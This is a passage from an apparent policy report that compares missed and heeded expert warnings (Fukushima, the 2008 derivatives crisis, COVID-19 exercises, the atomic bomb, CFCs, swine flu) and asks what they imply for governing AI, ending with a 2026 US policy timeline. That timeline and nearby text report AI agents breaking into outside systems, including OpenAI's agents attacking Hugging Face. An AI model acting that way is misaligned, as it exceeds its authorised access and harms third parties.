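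The most visible damage came from one kind of derivative, the credit default swap. The insurer AIG had used these swaps to promise payouts if mortgage-backed investments failed, but had not set aside enough money to cover them. The government eventually committed about $180 billion to save AIG.

No regulator had a duty to monitor the whole financial system. Different federal agencies supervised banks, securities firms and savings institutions, and the states supervised insurers. Born, Greenspan, Rubin and Levitt all sat on the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, but the group had no legal powers of its own. Congress didn't create a council to monitor the whole system until 2010.

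The International Monetary Fund could look across countries and markets, but it could only advise most countries. Its evaluators found that its work from 2004 to 2007 fell short in warning members about the build-up of risk, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2011). The Bretton Woods Project's *‘Groupthink’ IMF Slammed for Mistakes before Crisis* (2011) notes that the Fund had even promoted "light-touch regulation".

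*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the full report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, blames groupthink and a belief that a major crisis was unlikely in rich countries. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, had warned publicly in 2005 that financial innovation might be making a disaster more likely, but his argument had little effect on the Fund's work.

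The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, split over how much regulation would have helped. In January 2011, six of its ten members concluded that the crisis was avoidable and called the 2000 law a turning point in the lead-up. Born was one of the six, so she helped judge a dispute she had taken part in. Born (2013) repeats the majority's finding that decades of deregulation and failure to regulate new markets had left the financial system extremely fragile.

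Three of the dissenters thought the majority put too much weight on American regulation, because countries with quite different rules had suffered similar crises. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and saw no good evidence that derivatives had spread the damage between firms.

Some of Born's opponents later moved towards her view. Greenspan told the inquiry that credit default swaps "did create problems" (Kalyana 2011). Rubin testified that he had personally agreed with Born, but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in the 1990s, so an analyst could not have predicted AIG's losses from 1998 figures. Rules on reporting and collateral would probably have exposed AIG's position earlier or kept it smaller, but they would not have stopped lenders from making bad mortgages.

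### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid. A tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded most of the emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, which it later raised to 6.1. It had several reasons to doubt those figures:

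- In 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters estimated a 20 per cent chance that a large tsunami-generating earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. For any particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the chance was about 6 per cent.
- In 2007 a TEPCO team put the chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more at 10 per cent over 50 years, according to Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima*.
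- In March 2008 engineers working for TEPCO modelled the earthquake from the 2002 estimate as if it had happened off Fukushima. They calculated that the water could reach about 15.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

The engineers took the 15.7-metre figure to managers of TEPCO's nuclear division in June 2008. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the division's deputy head, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions behind it. Meanwhile, TEPCO left the plant's defences unchanged. It gave the figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

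TEPCO had some reason to ask for a second opinion, because nobody had a record of such an earthquake off Fukushima and specialists disagreed about whether one could happen there. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* treats the 2008 result as a trial calculation based on hypothetical assumptions. But the study would take years, and the company took no precautions against a tsunami of that size while it waited.

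Managers had heard that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. The Japanese government later put the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. Suppose that a wall costing 50 billion yen would have had an even chance of preventing the accident. Its break-even probability would be

*C* ÷ (*r* × *L*) = 50 billion ÷ (0.5 × 21.5 trillion) = about 0.5 per cent

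over the life of the wall. The government's estimate for the earthquake was about 6 per cent in 30 years, although not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. TEPCO's managers could not have known the eventual loss. Even if they had expected a loss ten times smaller, the break-even point would have been just under 5 per cent.

TEPCO was the first to have a duty to act, followed by the regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, to investigate. Tanaka, a member of the commission, recalls that it was the first Diet panel of private-sector experts (*Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation*).

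The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO was supposed to finish a safety review under new earthquake guidelines by June 2009, but it privately moved the date to January 2016, and the regulator did not make TEPCO finish sooner.

The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organisation, an official body, had already described a similar scenario, in which a 15-metre tsunami hit a plant behind a 13-metre breakwater and knocked out all its power. Greenpeace International cites this from annual reports that had been publicly available since 2008.

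The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. His commission also found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO", as quoted in a review from the International House of Japan (2026).

It is harder to say whether a different decision in July 2008 would have prevented the meltdowns. If the wall had taken four years, workers would still have been building it in March 2011, but TEPCO could have installed watertight doors and put generators on higher ground much sooner. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the tsunami, and staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 under control.

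The commission also warned that the earthquake might have damaged the plant before the tsunami arrived (*Fukushima man made disaster*, 2012). If so, keeping out the water might not have been enough to prevent the accident. The government's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, found no clear evidence that the shaking had disabled the main safety equipment.

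In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident. The majority thought that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably have failed anyway, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One of the four judges dissented, saying that waterproofing could have prevented the accident.

### COVID-19 and two influenza exercises

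Pandemic influenza had been at or near the top of Britain's risk register since the first public edition in 2008. In the 2017 edition, officials described a flu pandemic in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. They assessed new infectious diseases separately and expected up to 100 deaths from an outbreak.

COVID-19 killed more than 230,000 people in Britain. That is well within the range officials had estimated for influenza, but more than 2,000 times their figure for new infectious diseases, the category that included COVID-19.

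In October 2016 the government tested its plans in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic with about 950 participants. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, which could have caused between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's capacity was not "sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as quoted in The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

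The inquiry heard that the government then kept the lessons secret from local councils (Peters, in *Lloyd*). Councils arrange much of the care for elderly and disabled people, so they could have used the lessons.

By June 2020 the government had finished work on only eight of the 22 detailed lessons from Exercise Cygnus. This was partly because officials had stopped some pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without an agreement, a risk that, unlike the next pandemic, had a known date.

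Finishing the other 14 would have helped but would not have fixed the plan itself. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and given little thought to preventing its spread, so they had no adequate plans for mass testing, large-scale quarantine or a lockdown.

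They also had a chance to notice in February 2016, when health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing but did not change the strategy.

Responsibility for emergency planning was also spread across many institutions. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, lists this among the inquiry's main criticisms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a single ministerial committee in charge of preparing for such emergencies. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry also recommended that governments publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and an action plan within six. Had that rule been in force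 after Cygnus, Parliament and the councils could have seen which of the exercise's lessons the government had not acted on.

The American exercise came much closer to the event. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that travellers spread from China. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by Pulse, describes the scenario. In it, doctors found the first American case in Chicago, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days later. By then officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. COVID-19 has killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

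In October 2019, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) reported that the government had not set aside enough money for a severe pandemic, that its agencies were unsure who was responsible for what, and that manufacturers could not supply enough medical equipment. The administration then did little about many of these lessons, according to HuffPost, which summarises the same *New York Times* report.

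Doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January 2020, three months after the draft. That was hardly enough time for Congress to approve the money and for manufacturers to build up supplies. But officials could have settled who was in charge, which costs almost nothing. Instead, the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020, in the middle of the emergency.

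The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) presents COVID-19 as a failure of detection, in which governments did not recognise that the virus had crossed a threshold. This fairly describes February 2020, but it does not explain the years before, when both governments had identified a pandemic as a danger and rehearsed their response.

The British inquiry concluded that better preparation could have avoided some of the human and economic harm (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*), but it did not say how much. In a later report, from November 2025, it cited modelling which suggested that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or nearly half. Some scientists dispute that modelling, and it concerns a decision made in March 2020, not the unfinished work from 2016. The United States never set up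 a comparable national commission, so no such body has examined whether acting on Crimson Contagion would have saved lives.

### Where each estimate stopped

Several things went wrong in each case. The table shows which of the six links between an estimate and a decision had the failure that probably mattered most. These four cases cannot show how often officials are right to ignore a warning, because governments rarely hold inquiries into disasters that did not happen.

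| Case | Main broken link | What happened there | Would action have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 4: a body with the duty and power to act | No agency was responsible for a foreign threat to targets at home | Possibly. The commission and FBI witnesses disagreed about the best late chance |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 4: a body with the duty and power to act | Congress removed the CFTC's power over most private derivatives, and nobody oversaw the whole system | Partly, according to six of ten commissioners. Four dissented |
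| Fukushima, 2011 | 6: action | TEPCO commissioned a study and took no precautions in the meantime | Yes, according to the Diet's commission. The Supreme Court doubted that a sea wall would have worked |
| COVID-19, Britain | 2: a form that officials can use | Officials turned a sound estimate into a plan for influenza that did not aim to stop the spread | Some of it, according to the inquiry, which gave no figure for better preparation |
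| COVID-19, United States | 6: action | Officials identified gaps in money, supplies and leadership but left many of them open | Unknown. Three months was too short for most repairs |

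## Warnings that governments acted on, and what explains the difference

Governments sometimes act long before a danger is certain. Britain and the United States set out to make an atomic bomb before anyone knew whether it would work. In 1976, health officials vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an influenza pandemic that never came. American regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from spray cans before anyone had measured the damage to the ozone layer, and of the three decisions, only this one looks clearly right today.

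### The memorandum behind the atomic bomb

In 1939 Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. Officials still asked who owned the uranium in the Belgian Congo and let a few experiments go ahead. These steps cost very little, so even a tiny *p* could justify them under the cost-benefit rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

In early 1940, physicists thought that an atomic bomb would need tonnes of uranium. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazi Germany at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much it would need if it used pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) put the amount at about one pound, enough for an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. Frisch and Peierls thought that Germany might already be working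 on such a bomb, that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best defence would be to threaten to reply in kind. Since separating the uranium-235 would take several months at best, they argued that Britain could not wait to start until it knew that Germany had succeeded.

They admitted nobody had built such a weapon. They thought the only real uncertainty was the critical size, the smallest amount that would explode, and that scientists could settle it by separating a little uranium-235 and testing it. Officials therefore received an estimate, a reason for urgency and an affordable next step in one short document.

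A committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, met within weeks. According to the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's part in this. The government's first contracts with four universities totalled just £7,500. The MAUD Committee (1941) began with "more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a bomb was practicable. Its members estimated that it would contain about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that a plant would cost £5 million and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943. They wanted the work to have the highest priority, but said that very large spending could wait until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant.

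In Washington, the official in charge of uranium research, Lyman Briggs, locked the committee's papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941 to ask why nobody had replied. But Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had received a draft by another route, and he asked a new scientific panel to check the critical size and the bomb's destructive power. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British findings were influential because Bush and President Roosevelt trusted the scientists behind them. By the summer of 1942 the Americans were moving from research to production.

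Several of the estimates that persuaded them were badly wrong. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum put the critical mass of a plain sphere of uranium-235 at about one pound, but it is about 115 pounds. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the original figure far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. The first test came in July 1945, a year and a half after the MAUD Committee had expected the material for a bomb to be ready. The American plant that used the committee's preferred method cost about $500 million, some 25 times the committee's estimate at the wartime exchange rate, although the two designs were not identical. If British officials had known the true figures in 1940, they might well have decided that a bomb was out of reach.

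The fear of a German bomb was also mistaken. In 1942 German officials decided not to give a bomb priority, and by the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final while any doubt remained. The United States later used the bomb against Japan, which had no bomb of its own. Frisch and Peierls had thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians.

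The government responded very quickly to the expert estimate, but it did so by setting out to build the dangerous technology first, which is not what people who want governments to heed warnings about AI usually hope for.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what happens to CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, which shields the ground from that light:

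Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of them. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone when, in 1975, a federal task force concluded that restrictions on CFCs would be necessary unless new evidence removed the cause for concern. It suggested January 1978 as a reasonable date for them. This made restriction the default, whereas governments usually do nothing until the evidence is complete. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from almost all aerosols.

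CFC makers, led by DuPont, argued that the theory was unproven. But S. C. Johnson, which sold household sprays, had already promised in 1975 to stop using CFCs, and many customers were switching to pumps and roll-ons. Other propellants were available, and some were cheaper. The ban therefore ended roughly half of American CFC use at little cost, and it did not cover refrigerators or air conditioning.

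A worldwide agreement took another nine years. Meanwhile, the academy's central estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. Political interest fell too. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Scientists did not have firm proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole until some months later, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the talks had not relied on the hole. It very likely made some difference to the politicians at home, though.

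The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares this agreement with the later one on climate. He cites an official American estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even a hundredth of those benefits, $36 billion, would exceed the cost.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who headed the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC), called his vaccine advisers together on 10 March.

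Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, later reconstructed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They report that the programme reached more than 40 million people but that the disease never reappeared. According to their chapter *Sencer Decides*, most of the advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. In his memorandum to his superiors, Sencer called a pandemic "a strong possibility". American intelligence analysts would now describe the advisers' range as "almost no chance" to "very unlikely".

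Senior health officials later refused to give the health secretary or President Gerald Ford a numerical probability of a pandemic. They thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a personal judgement, and worse to do so in front of laymen. One adviser's reasoning did not depend on the probability. He considered four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. He thought only a pandemic without a programme would do avoidable harm to public health, and he counted a programme without a pandemic as harmless.

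A number would not necessarily have stopped the programme. Sencer put its cost at $134 million. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 45,000 Americans, a tenth of the 1918 toll he cited, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. The cost for each expected death prevented would have been:

- at 2 per cent: $134 million ÷ (0.02 × 22,500) = about $300,000
- at 20 per cent: $134 million ÷ (0.20 × 22,500) = about $30,000

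Buying vaccine was therefore defensible at either end of the range, but treating buying it and injecting it as one decision was a mistake. Manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks, and Sencer applied this "go or no go" deadline to the whole plan, including the vaccination of 213 million people in three months.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked the meeting what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile because immunity took two weeks to develop, and influenza could spread through a city in that time. This was a serious objection, but leading sceptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had returned.

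A trigger that delayed vaccination until a second outbreak would have reduced the expected harm from side effects. Officials suspended vaccination in December 1976 after linking it to Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases among 40 million. With the trigger, and a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a second outbreak, the expected number of extra cases would have been between 8 and 80. Nobody knew about this risk in March, but Alexander's general caution about injecting 200 million people did not depend on knowing it.

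In another chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine but made its use depend on an automatic trigger, such as a verified second outbreak of a given size. They also suggest that officials could have written down every assumption, including how many doses each person needed and how the public would react, so that someone could check them later. The only qualification Ford had publicly made was that a pandemic might not come. As long as his advisers told him that one was still possible, with unknown probability, he had no grounds for changing course, and Neustadt and Fineberg think anyone in his position would have had the same problem.

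### Comparing action with inaction

The table sets these three cases beside the four disasters that officials had assessed in advance, using Britain for COVID-19.

| Case | Owner with power to act | Available remedy | Cost of a first step | Organised opposition | Rival to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Only a research plan | Very low | None, because the work was secret | Germany |
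| CFCs in aerosols | Yes | Other propellants and pumps | Low | Strong, but companies were split | None |
| Swine flu | Yes | Vaccine | $134 million for the programme | Little at first, then from insurers | None |
| 11 September 2001 | Not for foreign threats to domestic targets | Partial | Low | Some, from airlines | An enemy that officials expected to strike abroad |
| Derivatives | Yes, until Congress intervened | Reporting and collateral rules | Moderate | Very strong | Foreign financial centres |
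| Fukushima | Yes | Watertight doors, higher generators or a sea wall | Low for doors, high for a wall | The plant's owner resisted the cost | None |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Spread across many bodies | Plans for testing and quarantine | Low | None, but other work took the staff | None |

The warnings governments acted on differ most clearly from the ones they didn't in having someone responsible for responding. In all three cases of early action, somebody with authority took charge within weeks or months. But this is not enough on its own, since TEPCO and its regulator both had a clear duty at Fukushima and still did not act in time.

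High cost does not explain inaction either. The bomb was by far the most expensive remedy, but the governments committed the money in stages. Opposition mattered most with derivatives, where the banks and most senior officials were united against action. The CFC makers were just as determined, but their customers could easily do without CFCs. Competition with a rival sped up work on the bomb but played no part in the other two successes.

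Deadlines may matter as much as the factors in the table. The egg orders set a deadline for Sencer, the ozone task force suggested a date, and the atomic scientists thought they were in a race. TEPCO faced no comparable pressure when it requested another study.

Seven cases are too few to prove much about five features. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, so some pattern would probably appear by chance. The cases are also famous, and it is much easier to judge after the event whether a remedy was available.

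### Five explanations for missed warnings

**Signals and noise.** Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how warnings get lost among other information. American intelligence had plenty of clues that Japan might attack, which she called signals, but they arrived among a mass of irrelevant or contradictory information, which she called noise. An agency with this problem needs better analysis. Her account fits the summer of 2001 fairly well, since most reports of an al-Qaeda attack pointed overseas. It does not fit Fukushima, where TEPCO's managers already had one clear calculation and needed to make a decision.

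**Unavoidable failure.** Richard Betts argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and each remedy has its own drawbacks. If officials respond to weaker evidence, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and people will stop listening. The 1976 swine flu programme supports his argument, because that one false alarm damaged public trust in the health authorities. A government that launched a mass programme whenever experts gave a 2 per cent chance of disaster would be wrong 49 times out of 50. But Betts's argument can also be used to excuse avoidable failures, such as that of Sencer's advisers to agree on a trigger, which they could have done without knowing anything more about the virus.

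Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins used the term "predictable surprises" in 2004 for disasters that leaders had all the information they needed to foresee. Typically, the leaders know that a problem is growing, fixing it costs money now for an uncertain benefit later, and a vocal minority gains from delay. Derivatives and CFCs both match this description closely, yet the United States acted on CFCs. Affordable alternatives probably made the difference for aerosols. The conditions Bazerman and Watkins describe explain well why delay is tempting, but an analyst cannot use them to predict which problems governments will neglect.

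**Credibility and receptivity.** *Warning about War* (2019), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on who gives it, what it contains and whether the recipient is willing to listen. The MAUD findings come close to a natural test of this, because Briggs and Bush received much the same material within months of each other. Briggs put it in a safe. Bush was already looking for a stronger study than his own experts had given him, and he used it to expand the programme. The test is imperfect, since Oliphant was also lobbying American scientists in person, but it suggests that a good estimate may need to reach a second recipient if the first does not act on it.

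**Voters' rewards.** In a 2009 paper, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. In the rule's terms, *p* × *r* × *L* was about 15 times *C*, but politicians had little electoral reason to spend money on preparation.

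That estimate is an average for floods, storms and similar events, which happen often enough to measure, and it would be wrong to apply it to AI. Swine flu also complicates the explanation, because it suggests that preparation may be unrewarding only while voters have not heard the warning. Ford chose to prepare while he was running for election in 1976. Sencer had pointed out in his memorandum that the administration could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness", and everyone involved could imagine the headlines if the memorandum leaked.

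These explanations are compatible because they concern different steps between an estimate and a decision, and probably no single one is correct for all disasters. Wohlstetter's is mainly about whether an estimate reaches the right people, Meyer and his colleagues' about whether it persuades them, and Healy and Malhotra's about how politicians rank it against everything else.

### Does the history of ignored warnings apply to AI?

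People who worry about AI often point to disasters that experts had foreseen. Set out in full, their argument is roughly this:

1. Before several disasters, officials had a documented assessment of the danger.
2. Acting on it would have prevented much of the harm.
3. Officials could have told at the time that this warning deserved action, unlike many others.
4. Warnings about transformative AI resemble those warnings in the ways that matter.
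5. Governments should therefore act on warnings about AI now.

Premise 1 is secure. Premise 2 is likely for Fukushima, disputed for derivatives and uncertain for 11 September.

Premise 3 is much weaker than it looks, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and rarely into warnings that came to nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts issue 100 equally serious warnings and 10 of them are correct. Officials act on half of each kind and prevent the disasters they prepare for. The results would be:

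| | Danger was real | Danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Officials acted | 5 disasters prevented | 45 unnecessary programmes |
| Officials did nothing | 5 disasters | 45 warnings that people forget |

Inquiries would examine the five disasters and find an ignored warning every time. Ignoring a warning led to disaster in 5 cases out of 50, but a reader of their reports might think it usually does. The five successes would be almost as hard to notice as the forgotten warnings. People still argue, for example, about whether repairing computers before the year 2000 prevented a disaster or was mostly unnecessary.

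Under the cost-benefit rule, a one-in-ten chance may still justify action. The invented table shows only that we cannot estimate the probability from a collection of disasters.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each outcome had been. Those who had been told the actual outcome judged it more likely than those who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Investigators of a disaster always know how it ended, so the best protection is a record made beforehand, such as TEPCO's tsunami calculation or the British government's list of unfinished lessons from its 2016 pandemic exercise.

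On premise 4, AI differs from the earlier cases in at least three ways.

*There is no base rate for AGI.* Japanese engineers could study centuries of earthquakes, and health officials could study several past pandemics, but AGI has no past cases. The atomic bomb and ozone depletion by CFCs had none either, yet the estimates for both were good enough to act on. Those scientists relied on well-tested physics or chemistry, and on experiments that could prove them wrong. AI forecasters have data on trends, but no accepted theory of how much capability makes a system dangerous, and so no threshold comparable to a bomb's critical mass.

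*Experts disagree more about AI.* The swine flu advisers' private estimates differed by a factor of ten. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of at least 70, partly because they concern different events. Governments acted on ozone even though the academy's estimates of the loss kept changing, but those estimates all predicted some loss, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the harm would happen at all.

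The best-informed forecasters of AI work for the companies that sell it. In the earlier cases, commercial interests usually worked against the warning. DuPont doubted the ozone theory, and TEPCO was slow to give its regulator the tsunami figure. With AI companies the bias could go both ways, because a company might exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive and play down the danger of the model it is selling this year. Bush set a sensible precedent when he had other scientists check the two numbers on which the MAUD findings depended.

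Because of these differences, past disasters are weak evidence that warnings about AI are right, though the differences don't show that the warnings are wrong. Estimates of how likely the warnings are to be right have to come from evidence about AI itself.

Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion would be too vague to use, because "act" could mean testing models, banning them or racing to build them. In 1940 the same kind of reasoning led to the atomic bomb. The history better supports the narrower recommendation that officials who receive a serious warning should take the affordable first step and write down what would make them go further or stop. This advice would be sound even if most warnings were false. Frisch and Peierls proposed such a first step, while Sencer left out the conditions for stopping.

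### Will governments act without a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that foresight will be enough to produce an international agreement. They argue that the United States and China both put national advantage first, that other countries fear losing access to the technology, and that international bodies cannot enforce rules. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait until the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. A crisis shortens deadlines and weakens the people who can block a decision. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis led to stricter international standards for banks.

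They do not want a crisis, and they concede that past crises have not reliably produced good rules. Their detailed case studies are the financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. These cases can help explain why some responses to a crisis work better than others, but they cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because testing that would require looking at agreements reached without one.

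Other people concerned about AI reject the idea that governments need a "warning shot", meaning an accident that kills enough people to change minds. They say public concern is already growing, and that job losses or less harmful incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, could create enough pressure. They also think most historical comparisons are misleading, because the first serious AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it. And while politicians could usually survive the disasters they failed to prevent, an AI catastrophe might kill them too, so they would treat it like the threat of war once they understood this.

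Their favourite comparison, nuclear weapons, supports only part of this. Governments took the bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building it. Serious proposals for international control came in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and failed. The argument also depends on leaders coming to believe in the danger through reasoning alone, but many people change their minds only after something frightening happens.

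Ozone is the better test, though the evidence is mixed. The United States banned CFC aerosols on the basis of a laboratory finding and a calculation, before any damage was visible, which is strong evidence that a government can restrict a profitable product because of a forecast. But the ban was national and easy to comply with. The global agreement, the Montreal Protocol, came only after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, although diplomats had agreed on a framework treaty two months before scientists published the discovery. A costly international agreement on AI would be closer to the Montreal Protocol than to the aerosol ban, and harder to achieve than either, because neither superpower thought that CFCs would decide the balance of power.

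Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan even if Wilkinson and colleagues are right about the politics. The crisis would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough that they could still respond, and nobody can control how severe it is. It might also lead to worse policy. If Americans blamed China for an AI-assisted attack, Congress might fund a faster AI race instead of supporting a treaty.

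Both sides have reason to support much the same preparation. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before governments are ready to sign them, and giving national authorities emergency powers that take effect under conditions agreed in advance, subject to court review. It cites the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. The United States had a full draft years before enough countries wanted it, so negotiators could move quickly when they did. A draft AI treaty would be useful after a disaster, and also if voters or leaders changed their minds before any disaster happened.

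## The United States in 2026: warnings, incidents and decisions

In 2026, people inside AI companies issued public warnings, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and AI became an issue in the November elections. The United States had no AI disaster that year comparable to Chernobyl or the financial crisis.

| Date | Warning, incident or political event | Federal response | Compulsory for companies? |
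|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing of models before release | No |
| June | | Commerce Department puts temporary export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes, until it lifted them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents | No immediate presidential decision | |
| September | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning, the company's chief executive calls for slower development, and companies disclose more break-ins | Trump calls safety warnings a "hoax", and Republican senators block two safety bills | |
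| 29 September | | White House Accord and Executive Order 14434 | No |
| 4 October | | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | No |
| Mid-October | | The task force adopts its charter, and the trade commission sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Only the subpoenas |
| 16 October | | Three agencies publish practices for handling AI incidents | No |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | | |
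| 16 November | | Commerce restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres | Yes |
| 3 December | | Officials and six companies agree dates for carrying out the Accord | No |

All the compulsory measures in the table used powers that agencies already had. None of the main AI safety bills had become law by early December.

### June: voluntary testing and export controls

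Executive Order 14409 came seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Under the order, a company may ask the government whether a new model meets a classified threshold for hacking ability, and may give officials up to 30 days' access before release, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to design this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 order that Trump had rescinded.

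The threshold concerns what a model can do now, so officials can apply it without estimating when AGI will arrive. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models cross it.

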